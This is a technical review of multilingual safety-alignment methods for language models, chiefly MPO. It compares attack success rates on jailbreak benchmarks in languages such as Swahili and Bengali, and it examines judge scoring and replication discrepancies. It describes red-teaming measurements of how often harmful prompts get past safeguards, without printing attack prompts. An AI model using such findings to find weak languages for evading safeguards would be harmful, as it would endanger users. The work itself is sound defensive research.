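The result with MPO's loss fits the first possibility better. MPO's targets come from the reward gap between the two English answers. In the experiments with constant targets, only targets of 1.58 or more brought the average ASR below 6%, so an ASR of 5.6% on the LIDR data suggests that the English gaps were large. Under the original procedure, many English pairs would have contained two refusals, one original and one translated. The gap between those should usually be smaller. This evidence is indirect, since a model may also strongly prefer its own English wording to a translation.

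If the pairs were translated refusals and unsafe answers, the 34.5% measures how well DPO with a likelihood term works with Llama's own translations. It would not be evidence of whether ranking answers by language of origin makes a model safer or less safe.

#### Why Bengali and Swahili got worse

Llama writes Bengali and Swahili poorly, so its translations into them were probably poor. The likelihood term trains the model to reproduce the preferred text, whatever its quality, and the MultiJail scoring counts incoherent answers as successful attacks. Some of the failures at 80% could therefore be garbled refusals. The share of irrelevant answers would show whether they are, but Zhao and colleagues report only the combined rate.

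A likelihood term isn't always harmful, however. ORPO and CPO also combine a likelihood term with a preference term. On the pairs from Google Translate, ORPO had the lowest ASR of the nine alternatives to MPO in both Bengali (18.7%) and Swahili (21.3%), while CPO had 67.0% in both. So the outcome depends on the rest of the loss and perhaps on the settings.

The pairs must have contained something useful, because MPO's loss reduced ASR to 8.9% in Bengali and 11.1% in Swahili with the same data. But switching to MPO's loss removes the likelihood term, divides by length, sets a finite target and adds the retention term, all at the same time. Running LIDR's loss without the likelihood term on this data, and with that term on the Google pairs, would help to identify which change mattered.

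#### The MAPO data

MAPO's ranking is closer to what safety training needs because it compares content. If the English answer is a refusal, the most similar of the model's own Swahili answers will usually be a refusal too. This works only if the model sometimes refuses in Swahili. When every sampled answer is harmful, MAPO still labels one as preferred.

Plain DPO on this data lowered ASR in every language except Swahili, where it rose by five points. Across the three sources of pairs (Google Translate, MAPO and LIDR), average ASR ranged from 4.7% to 6.0% with MPO's loss and from 14.7% to 34.5% with the DPO-based losses. On this one model, the choice of loss affected ASR more than the source of the pairs did.

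A model's English answers can also improve safety without any ranking. Zhao and colleagues tested SDRRL, which trains a model on data distilled from its own answers in a language with plentiful text. Llama's average attack success rate fell to 12.4%, though it was 21.9% in Bengali and 21.6% in Swahili. SDRRL did better than plain DPO on any of the data they tried, but not as well as MPO.

### Scoring other languages with English preferences

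LIDR gives every pair the same kind of label, regardless of the quality of the individual answers. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues, who had also proposed LIDR, replaced this label with a score for each answer.

The score comes from a model that has already had DPO training in English. Comparing that model with its checkpoint from before the training gives an implicit reward, as in the DPO formula. Yang and colleagues apply this reward to answers in other languages, but they show the model the prompt in English:

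$$R_c(x^t, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid G(x^t))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid G(x^t))} - \alpha |y|$$

Here $G(x^t)$ is the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in language $t$. The last term penalizes the answer's length, and this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in LIDR's loss. A Spanish answer gets a high reward if English preference training made it a more probable reply to $G(x^t)$.

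In a hypothetical example with two Spanish answers, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.005. The first answer has 100 tokens, and English training raised its log-probability from −135 to −120, so its reward is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The second has 200 tokens, and the same training raised its log-probability from −250 to −232, so its reward is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Without the length penalty, the second answer would have the higher reward.

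In each round, the model writes ten answers to every prompt in every language. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a preference pair, and the model trains on the pairs with the same loss as in LIDR. Yang and colleagues used 3,000 prompts per language and chose $\alpha$ separately for each language so that preferred and dispreferred answers had about the same average length.

#### How accurate the scores are

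They compared this reward with three alternatives. For each language, the table shows the share of 100 pairs in which GPT-4o's choice matched the reward's.

| How an answer gets its score | English | Average of Spanish, Russian, German and French | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, answer in its own language | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Prompt and answer in the same language | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
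| English prompt, answer translated into English | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Separate reward model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The first three methods are identical in English, so the column for the other four languages is better for comparing them. Showing the prompt in English raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.65, which is unlikely to be chance. The separate reward model, which other researchers trained on votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, was about as accurate as the main method.

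Scoring the answers after translating them into English did no better than chance. Training on the resulting pairs also made the model worse in every language except English. In German, for example, its length-adjusted win rate on X-AlpacaEval fell from 10.2% to 6.1%, whereas the main method raised it to 14.5%.

Two differences may explain the apparent conflict between this and LIDR's premise that translation preserves the ranking. GPT-4 judged LIDR's translated answers by reading them, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words, and translation changes the words even when it keeps the meaning. The ten answers to a prompt also come from one model in one language, so they probably differ less from each other than an English answer and a Russian one do.

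The result also matters for MPO, which calculates its target-language gaps from the probabilities of machine-translated answers. MPO is less vulnerable to the problem because it doesn't use those probabilities to decide which answer is better, and because a refusal differs from a harmful answer much more than two attempts at the same task differ. Still, the result is another reason to distrust the gap on any single pair.

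#### Results and the missing safety test

Yang and colleagues started with a Llama-3-8B model already trained with DPO on open English data. Two rounds of training raised its average win rate in the five languages from 13.7% to 26.4%. The length-adjusted rate rose less, from 12.3% to 18.2%, so longer answers account for part of the improvement. LIDR's best length-adjusted rate from the same starting point was 13.9%.

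On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in the original LIDR experiments, LIDR raised the length-adjusted win rate from 13.7% to 17.6% in the first round, but the rate fell to 16.8% in the second. The second-round gain in the raw win rate therefore seems to come from longer answers. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding reached 22.0% on the same model.

As with MPO, a fixed reference model worked better than an updated one. In the second round, Yang and colleagues calculated the rewards with either the original checkpoint or the first-round model as the reference. Using the original led to shorter answers and a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2%, compared with 16.7% using the first-round model. The method needs a suitable checkpoint from before preference training, which the developers of many open models don't release.

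Yang and colleagues did not test safety. Their benchmarks cover instruction following, conversation, knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and the judge's instructions for comparing answers contain nothing about harm. In principle the method could transfer safety from English to other languages, because the reward reflects whatever preferences the model learned from its English training. If that training made the model more likely to refuse harmful English prompts, a Swahili refusal could get a higher reward than a harmful Swahili answer.

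That would help only if at least one of the ten answers were a refusal. Qwen2.5 failed on 98.1% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. If each sampled answer had the same chance of failing, all ten would fail for about 82% of prompts, and for those prompts training would teach the model to prefer one failed answer to another. MPO avoids this because it supplies a translated refusal for every prompt.

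The method's general gains in Swahili were also small. In a separate experiment on lower-resource languages, two rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili and from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali.

### Rewarding similarity to English answers

The reward can also come from the model's internal activations. In Multilingual Self-Alignment, the basic method in *LaCoMSA* (Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026), the model writes ten English answers to a prompt and several in the target language. The reward for a target-language answer is its average similarity to the English answers, measured on activations from the middle of the network, where texts with the same meaning tend to have similar activations in any language. The answers with higher rewards become the preferred ones in DPO training.

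When a model is rewarded for resembling an English answer, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write in English. After two rounds, the model answered only 0.6% of the Spanish prompts on X-AlpacaEval in Spanish, down from 75%, and its average length-adjusted win rate fell from 12.3% to 6.4%. Tran and colleagues corrected this by reducing the reward for answers whose final-layer activations are closer to typical English than to the target language. With that change, the win rate rose to 19.1%, slightly above the 18.2% for implicit cross-lingual rewarding from the same starting model.

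They did not test safety either. MultiJail scores could easily miss a drift into English, because an English refusal of a Bengali prompt would probably still count as safe.

### Ranking English and target-language answers together

*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) introduces Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), which directly discourages that drift. CRPO takes labeled English preference pairs and uses both the English answers and their translations as candidate replies to a target-language prompt. For a Swahili prompt, it ranks the answers from best to worst as follows: preferred Swahili, preferred English, dispreferred Swahili, dispreferred English.

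The loss covers all six comparisons among the four answers:

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is DPO's implicit reward for answer $i$. Each term is the DPO loss for one comparison, multiplied by a weight $\Delta_{ij}$ that depends on how far apart the two answers are in the ranking. The objective also includes a likelihood term for the preferred target-language answer.

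Lee and colleagues trained on about 2,700 pairs per language, translated by GPT-5, and compared each model with a version that had received only supervised training. Llama-3-8B with CRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 61.8% in Swahili and 53.9% in Bengali, compared with 46.2% and 34.8% with standard DPO on the same data. The difference was much smaller in Korean, where the win rate was 68.5% with CRPO and 65.0% with DPO.

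The main experiments measure instruction following and knowledge, so CRPO's effect on refusals is unknown. Applied to safety pairs, its order would rank an English refusal above a harmful Swahili answer, which puts safety ahead of language. But it would also rank the harmful Swahili answer above the harmful English one, so one of the six comparisons would make harmful Swahili text relatively more probable.

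## Safety results in the languages used for training

MPO has far more safety results than LIDR, which Zhao and colleagues tested on a single model. They compared MPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and eight preference methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. They trained with every method on the same 700 pairs and tuned the settings for each one.

The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent, averaged over the languages in each test. MultiJail covers English and five of the six target languages, since it has no Japanese prompts. AdvBench-X covers all seven languages. CSRT has a single rate because its prompts mix languages.

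| Model | Test | Untrained | Best alternative | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 31.9 | 11.5 (ORPO) | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-X | 20.9 | 3.5 (ORPO) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CSRT | 18.1 | 3.5 (IPO) | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 11.0 | 8.8 (ORPO) | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-X | 3.7 | 2.6 (ORPO) | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CSRT | 4.8 | 4.8 (KTO) | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | 37.6 | 33.2 (R-DPO) | 30.3 |
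| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench-X | 25.3 | 23.5 (SFT) | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CSRT | 34.6 | 30.2 (ORPO) | 26.4 |

MPO had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) in every comparison. Its lead was largest on Llama, which failed on 603 of 1,890 MultiJail prompts before training, 217 after ORPO and 104 after MPO. Gemma was much safer before training, so it had less room to improve. MPO roughly halved Gemma's ASR in Chinese, Korean and Swahili, but lowered it only from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali and by a single prompt in Arabic. On CSRT, only MPO made Gemma safer.

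The Qwen figures come from the run anchored to Chinese. With English as the anchor, MPO no longer had the best result on MultiJail, but it still had the best results on AdvBench-X and CSRT (27.9% on CSRT).

The AdvBench-X results also complicate the earlier suspicion that the translated Swahili pairs themselves reduce safety. Most of the alternatives raised Llama's Swahili ASR on MultiJail, but on AdvBench-X seven of the nine lowered it, most of them by more than half, and MPO lowered it from 48.6% to 5.4%. If the Swahili pairs do reduce safety, the effect depends on the kind of prompt. AdvBench-X's blunt instructions may be easier for a model to recognize as harmful than some of MultiJail's questions.

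Zhao and colleagues do not mention a separate set of prompts for choosing the settings. If they chose the settings by test results, the reported rates are somewhat too low for every trained model. This probably doesn't explain MPO's lead, because SimPO and R-DPO had more combinations of settings to choose from. A bigger limitation is that they report one result per method and don't indicate how much repeated runs would vary.

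### Why Qwen2.5 gained less

Qwen's average ASR on MultiJail fell by only seven points, and in Swahili it was still 92.4% after training. A model that can't write coherent Swahili can't write a coherent refusal in it, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the gain from safety training depends on how well a model already handles the language.

Their own ability tests allow a rough check of this explanation. The table lists each model's scores before training next to its MultiJail ASR. The math column shows the percentage of grade-school problems solved.

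| Language | Model | MT-Bench | Math | ASR before | ASR after MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Qwen2.5 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 98.1 | 92.4 |
| Swahili | Llama-3.1 | 4.0 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| Swahili | Gemma-2 | 6.2 | 75.2 | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| Bengali | Qwen2.5 | 4.5 | 35.2 | 73.0 | 53.7 |
| Bengali | Llama-3.1 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 12.4 |
| Bengali | Gemma-2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

The Swahili results fit well with the idea that models end up safer in languages they handle better, but the Bengali results don't. Qwen was better at Bengali than Llama on both measures, yet its attack success rate after MPO was more than four times as high. Llama also ended up slightly safer in Bengali than Gemma, even though Gemma is much better at the language.

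A model probably needs a minimum level of ability before training on 100 prompts can help much, but above that level something else matters. None of the nine alternatives brought Qwen's Bengali ASR below 58%, so the cause may be Qwen itself or the translated data. The Qwen and Llama runs also differed in anchor and $\beta$, which could contribute.

Zhao and colleagues also used MPO to train Aya-101, a model built to cover many languages, with English as the anchor. They report lower ASRs in all seven languages of AdvBench-X, in one case down from 20.3% to 9.8%. Wide language coverage had evidently not made the model safe in those languages before MPO.

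### A less favorable test in ten languages

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with MPO in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. They ran Zhao and colleagues' published code on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with training data in ten languages, and tested the models on 180 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts held out from training. GPT-4o scored each answer for safety. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, so higher is better here.

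| Language | Qwen2.5, untrained | Qwen2.5, MPO | Gemma-2, untrained | Gemma-2, MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 81.1 | 95.6 | 89.4 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 81.7 | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| Russian | 93.3 | 82.2 | 96.1 | 87.8 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 77.2 | 92.8 | 85.6 |
| Arabic | 93.9 | 78.3 | 97.2 | 87.2 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 85.0 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 4.4 | 94.4 | 76.7 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 70.6 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
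| Pashto | 21.1 | 59.4 | 41.1 | 70.6 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 42.8 | 18.9 | 42.2 |
| Average | 59.6 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 79.0 |

MPO raised Qwen's average by six points and lowered Gemma's by three. Qwen improved a great deal in Bengali, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, but became less safe in all five high-resource languages. In English, its safe answers fell from 168 to 146 out of 180, a drop too large to put down to chance. Gemma improved only in Pashto and Kurdish.

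The standard deviation of the ten languages' rates fell from 36 to 24 points on Qwen and from 26 to 13 on Gemma. Some of this convergence came from the high-resource languages getting worse, which is not an improvement. The gap between the averages of the five high-resource and five low-resource languages shrank by 39 points on Qwen and 13 on Gemma. Declines in the high-resource languages accounted for about a third of that reduction on Qwen and nearly three-quarters on Gemma.

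Bu and colleagues also trained both models with plain DPO on the English pairs alone. These models averaged 66.4% on Qwen and 81.5% on Gemma, slightly higher than MPO with all ten languages. But the gains were distributed very differently across languages, with Qwen reaching 99.4% in English and only 17.2% in Kurdish.

The paper's method did far better than either, averaging 95.9% and 96.8%. It adds a term to English DPO that pulls the model's internal representations of the same prompt in different languages toward a common direction.

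MPO looked much better in the same study's second test, on MultiJail. Across the five MultiJail languages that were among the ten used in training, MPO lowered Qwen's average ASR from 17.3% to 4.2%, with an improvement in every language, while English-only DPO lowered it to 10.5%. Gemma's average fell from 4.4% to 3.7% with MPO and to 2.7% with DPO. Any explanation of why studies of MPO disagree therefore also has to account for the difference between this study's two tests.

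### What each judge counts as a failure

The two tests disagree most clearly on Swahili. Bu and colleagues report that Qwen gave unsafe answers to 97 of the 315 Swahili prompts in MultiJail before MPO and only 1 after it. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 11 of Qwen's 180 Swahili answers as safe before MPO and only 8 after it. The difference in prompts can hardly explain such a large gap between the two tests.

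For MultiJail, the judge sorts answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, where invalid means irrelevant or not a natural sentence. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it scores answers from 0 to 10 and is instructed to reward those that follow the user's instructions and provide harmless information. That scale has no separate category for nonsense, so a garbled answer is likely to get a low score and count as unsafe.

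Bu and colleagues do not say whether they count invalid answers as successful attacks on MultiJail, but their figures suggest that they don't. Untrained Qwen had a Swahili attack success rate of 30.8% in their test. The same model had a rate of 98.1% on the same prompts when tested by Zhao and colleagues, who count irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

The Swahili results are consistent once we account for how incoherent answers are scored. When these answers count as failures, Qwen fails on more than 90% of Swahili prompts both before and after MPO in both studies, but the failures nearly disappear when they don't count. MPO may have replaced harmful Swahili answers with incoherent ones, which would make the model less dangerous without teaching it to refuse.

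Gemma's Swahili results support the same interpretation. Its share of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 94.4% to 76.7%, while its ASR on MultiJail also fell, from 7.0% to 2.5%. A rise in answers that are neither harmful nor sensible would produce both changes. The share of invalid answers would show whether this happened, but neither study reports it.

The studies also define a safe answer differently. Zhao and colleagues accept only a meaningful refusal, whereas the MultiJail instructions that Bu and colleagues used also accept any answer without unsafe content. A harmless lecture on a dangerous topic could therefore count as safe under the MultiJail instructions but not under Zhao and colleagues' definition.

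These choices change a model's measured safety even before training. The table gives the ASRs, in percent, that three studies measured on MultiJail before training. The third study, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), counts an attack as successful when the answer fulfills the harmful intent of the prompt.

| Model and language | Zhao and colleagues | Bu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
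|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Korean | 52.4 | – | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1, Bengali | 49.5 | – | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2, Korean | 14.6 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2, Bengali | 20.3 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5, Bengali | 73.0 | 33.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 98.1 | 30.8 | – |

A looser definition of failure should lower every figure, but Llama's Bengali rate is higher in the third study than in the first. Differences in how the models generated their answers may also contribute. *LASA* (2026), which proposes another safety-training method, gives untrained Llama an average of 21.0% over ten languages, compared with 31.9% over Zhao and colleagues' six. An ASR after training is therefore hard to interpret without the untrained rate from the same study.

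### Differences in the training data

Scoring explains the Swahili results better than the English ones. Qwen writes fluent English, so a sudden rise in nonsensical English answers would be surprising. Something in the training may have made its English answers worse.

Zhao and colleagues trained MPO on 100 harmful prompts and had each model write its own refusals. Bu and colleagues used 2,835 prompts and took both the safe and the unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, where a different model, Alpaca3-8B, had written them.

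The source of the safe answers affects MPO more than most methods, because the English answer pair also sets the target for every other language. A model tends to assign higher probability to its own wording, so the English reward gap, and therefore the target, is probably smaller when another model wrote both answers. In the experiments with constant targets, Llama was much less safe with small targets than with large ones. Bu and colleagues do not report their reward gaps, so the size of their targets is unknown.

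The amount of training may also matter. With the original batch size and two passes through the data, 2,835 prompts in ten languages would require about 7,000 updates, 40 times as many as in the original experiments. With the $\beta$ of 1.5 that Zhao and colleagues used for Qwen and Gemma, the loss pulls every gap toward two-thirds of the English one, even if that means narrowing it. A run of 175 tiny updates may end long before the gaps narrow much, but 7,000 updates could bring the model close to the minimum of the loss, where the gaps in the strong languages are smaller than before training.

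This explanation would account for the pattern on Qwen, where strong languages declined and most weak ones improved. It fits Gemma less well, since Bengali and Urdu also declined. It also assumes that Bu and colleagues kept the original settings, and they write that they changed only the data source. Training on Bu and colleagues' data for 175 updates, or on Zhao and colleagues' data for 7,000, would be an inexpensive test.

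The problem seems to come from combining these answers with MPO's loss. Poor data can't fully explain it, because training Qwen with DPO on the English part of the same data made it safer in English.

Bu and colleagues acknowledge that data quality may make some methods do worse than in their original papers. They argue that every method should train on the same data, and that this choice doesn't affect their comparison of differences between languages. Using the same data is a fair way to compare losses. But the model's own refusals are part of the MPO recipe, and if replacing them lowers the targets, the results change in every language. Bu and colleagues' test shows that MPO is sensitive to how developers build the pairs, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on an existing data set.

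The studies also trained on different sets of languages, though both included English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Zhao and colleagues added Korean, while Bu and colleagues added Russian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. Pashto and Kurdish account for much of the improvement on Qwen and all of it on Gemma, so MPO's results would look worse if averaged over only the shared languages. Across those six languages, Qwen's average rate of safe answers fell from 72.5% to 66.7%.

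### Figures copied from the original paper

Two other papers from 2026 contain MPO results that are not replications. Zhang and colleagues train only a small set of neurons that matter for refusal in English. In their comparison, MPO's average ASR on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali is 5.1% for Llama and 7.2% for Gemma. Each individual MultiJail figure matches the one in Zhao and colleagues' paper to two decimal places.

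The AdvBench-X figures also match the published ones, except that Gemma's rate in Bengali is 2.50% instead of 4.22%. This is probably a copying error, since the figure in the neighboring Korean column is also 2.50%. Zhang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B out of the comparison because the other methods had no published results for it, which also suggests that they relied on published figures.

The comparison with MPO is unreliable because the paper copied the MPO figure from separate tests. Untrained Llama had a Bengali attack success rate (ASR) of 65.7% in the paper's own tests, but 49.5% in the tests that produced the MPO figure. The lower Bengali ASR of the paper's method (6.0% against 12.4% for MPO) could reflect a better method, a different scoring rule or both.

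Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, extend this idea from single neurons to connections between neurons in successive layers, and train only those connections. Their figures for MPO and the untrained models are also identical to the original ones. MPO's averages, 6.2% on Llama and 7.4% on Gemma, differ only because they cover five languages. Their own method averages 4.6% and 2.3%, but the same doubt applies to this comparison.

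The first paper also shares two authors with the MPO paper, and the second shares one. Neither adds independent evidence about MPO, so counting them as replications would greatly overstate how well its results are confirmed.

### Newer and larger models

The newest model with MPO results is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Qin and colleagues trained it with MPO in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali while testing their self-distillation method. MPO lowered its ASR on MultiJail from 12.7% to 3.8% in Arabic and from 22.2% to 10.8% in Bengali, while DPO lowered it only to 8.9% and 15.6%.

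MPO clearly succeeded in Arabic and Bengali on a model outside its original experiments, but simple supervised fine-tuning did just as well, with 3.8% in Arabic and 8.9% in Bengali. The average across all ten tested languages fell from 21.7% before training to 12.4% with MPO and 17.1% with fine-tuning. Most of MPO's advantage in that average comes from the six languages that were absent from the training data.

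Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 re-judge the same answers, and the ranking of the methods was consistent. So the choice of judge model probably matters less than the rules it follows.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) also tested MPO in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, which presents their own method of changing a small share of a model's weights in a single calculation, without training. They counted unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts per language. MPO lowered the average count on models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families, but raised the count in one language on one model.

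No published study appears to have tested MPO on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation and attribute it to a lack of computing power. Results from small models may not carry over. When Bu and colleagues ran English-only DPO on three sizes of Qwen2.5, the average share of safe answers in ten languages rose by 16 percentage points with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 with 3 billion and 7 with 7 billion. They suggest that larger models rely less on representations shared between languages, so safety training in one language spreads less to the others. However, three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and MPO may depend less on this spread because it trains in every target language.

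MPO would also do little for some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, because they have almost no safety gap between languages. Olmo-3.1-32B has a large gap, so it would be a better candidate.

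## Safety results in languages left out of training

Developers can't apply MPO directly to most languages. The loss requires a translated prompt, refusal and unsafe answer for each target language, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no translation system that could produce them. Speakers of those languages benefit only if safety carries over from the languages in the training data.

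Nothing in the loss makes this happen. Suppose a model trains on Korean pairs, and developers then test it in Swahili as a held-out language, meaning one that is absent from the training data. Write $u$ for the held-out language, $t$ for the trained one and $\eta$ for the learning rate. To a first approximation, and ignoring the retention term, one update on a trained pair changes the held-out reward gap by

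$$\Delta \mathrm{RG}^u \approx -2\eta\beta\left(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}\right)\left(\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^u \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t\right)$$

The product of the two gradients measures how much a change that widens the Korean gap also widens the Swahili one. If the two languages share little inside the model, the product is close to zero and the Swahili gap barely changes. The first bracket shrinks to zero as Korean reaches its target, so training then stops widening the Swahili gap, however small it still is. Llama's average gaps start at 0.29 in Korean and 0.05 in Swahili. If the Swahili gap grew a third as much as the Korean gap, it would reach only about 0.48 by the time the Korean gap reached 1.58.

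Zhao and colleagues tested MPO on MultiJail and AdvBench-X only in languages they had used for training, although MultiJail also has prompts in Italian, Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. The evidence on held-out languages comes mainly from researchers who compared MPO with their own methods.

### Three training languages, ten test languages

The most direct test is in *LASA*, which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with MPO and five other standard methods, using only English, Chinese and Korean data. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals and translated the data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after MPO, on MultiJail and on a translated version of HarmBench. Judging by the figures, each test used about 100 prompts per language.

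| Language | Llama, MultiJail | Llama, HarmBench | Qwen, MultiJail | Qwen, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 13 → 1 | 11 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 9 → 3 |
| Chinese (trained) | 13 → 1 | 16 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 8 → 2 |
| Korean (trained) | 37 → 3 | 48 → 10 | 5 → 2 | 19 → 10 |
| Italian | 11 → 2 | 16 → 1 | 6 → 2 | 9 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 14 → 1 | 10 → 1 | 5 → 3 | 10 → 3 |
| Arabic | 11 → 1 | 21 → 4 | 8 → 3 | 15 → 5 |
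| Thai | 17 → 2 | 27 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 17 → 6 |
| Javanese | 9 → 0 | 12 → 6 | 8 → 5 | 26 → 9 |
| Bengali | 39 → 14 | 65 → 19 | 27 → 16 | 52 → 32 |
| Swahili | 46 → 28 | 58 → 31 | 56 → 46 | 86 → 72 |

Safety carried over well to five of the seven held-out languages, where no failure rate after training exceeds 9%. Most of the remaining failures are in Bengali and Swahili, which account for 42 of Llama's 48 held-out failures on MultiJail. The amount of available text doesn't fully explain the difference. The study also classes Javanese as low-resource, yet Llama was safer in Javanese than in English on MultiJail even before training.

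When Zhao and colleagues included translated Swahili and Bengali pairs in training in the original experiments, MPO cut Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail by 71% in Swahili and 75% in Bengali. Without those languages, the cuts here are 39% and 64%. Leaving a language out seems to reduce the safety gain much more in Swahili than in Bengali, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different training data and scoring rules.

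The Swahili figures are also the least reliable. People checked the GPT-4o judge's labels on 200 of Llama's answers and found that 96.5% were correct overall but only 80% in Swahili, or four errors in what appears to be a sample of 20. The judge had no separate label for incoherent answers, so it could have counted some as safe. This probably explains why untrained Qwen failed on 56% of Swahili prompts here but 98% in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

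### Whether matching reward gaps has an advantage

MPO improves safety in held-out languages, but so does ordinary preference training. The next table averages the *LASA* results over the seven held-out languages. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

| Method | Llama, MultiJail | Llama, HarmBench | Qwen, MultiJail | Qwen, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
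| Untrained | 21.0 | 29.9 | 16.1 | 30.7 |
| ORPO | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 18.3 |
| MPO | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 18.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.7 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| DPO | 10.3 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| CPO | 9.4 | 13.4 | 11.9 | 22.6 |

MPO did better than DPO and CPO in all four columns, but ORPO tied with it in one and beat it in the other three. Across about 2,800 answers in total, ORPO had 223 failures, KTO 286, MPO 321 and supervised fine-tuning 328. On MultiJail, KTO lowered Llama's failure rate to 19% in Swahili and 9% in Bengali, compared with 28% and 14% for MPO. On Qwen, KTO did better than MPO in Bengali (11% against 16%) but worse in Swahili (57% against 46%).

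The DPO figures for Llama are uncertain because the paper's main results and appendix disagree. The appendix, which the table above follows, gives 29% for Swahili on MultiJail, while the main results give 19%. Using the main results, DPO's held-out averages would be about 7.6% on MultiJail and 11.6% on HarmBench. DPO would still do worse than MPO, but only slightly on MultiJail.

MPO's result here is much weaker than in the trained languages, where it had the lowest average in all of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. Its finite target might be one reason, since methods without one keep increasing the margin in Korean, which could also increase it further in Swahili. But DPO and CPO have no finite target, and they did worse than MPO. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o, rather than the model itself, wrote the refusals in the training data, which may have made MPO's targets too small. Zhao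 and colleagues describe tuning the learning rate for each method but don't mention tuning $\beta$, which also sets the size of MPO's target.

*LASA*'s own method finds the middle layer where a model's activations group prompts more by meaning than by language. It trains a small classifier at that layer to detect harmful prompts, then conditions the model's answer on the classifier's output. With the same three training languages, it lowered Swahili ASR on MultiJail to 8% on Llama and 13% on Qwen, so these models can be made safer in Swahili than MPO made them.

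Bu and colleagues also tested their ten-language MPO models and English-only DPO models in the five MultiJail languages absent from both methods' training data: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods tied at an average failure rate of 3.62%, or 57 failures in 1,575 answers, down from 127 before training. On Gemma-2-9B, MPO had 39 failures and DPO had 44, a difference that chance could easily explain.

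MPO used about 15 million tokens of training text in this study, and DPO used about 0.6 million. MPO's extra translations did not measurably improve safety in the five languages left out of training, though they did help in some of the languages they covered, such as Bengali and Kurdish on Qwen. Before training, failure rates in those five languages were no higher than about 10%, so the tie between MPO and DPO is weak evidence about languages in which a model fails often.

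Qin and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B are more favorable to MPO, whose lead over supervised fine-tuning came mostly from the six held-out languages. Across the three studies, MPO is a reasonable choice for unseen languages but not consistently better than other preference methods.

### Training in one language and testing in another

If English-only DPO can match MPO in held-out languages, a developer might not need translations. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this idea more thoroughly. They trained their refusal-stripped Llama models on single languages and also ran DPO on four mixtures of the 12 European languages. The table gives average ASR in percent for the six languages they class as high-resource and the six they class as low-resource.

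| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
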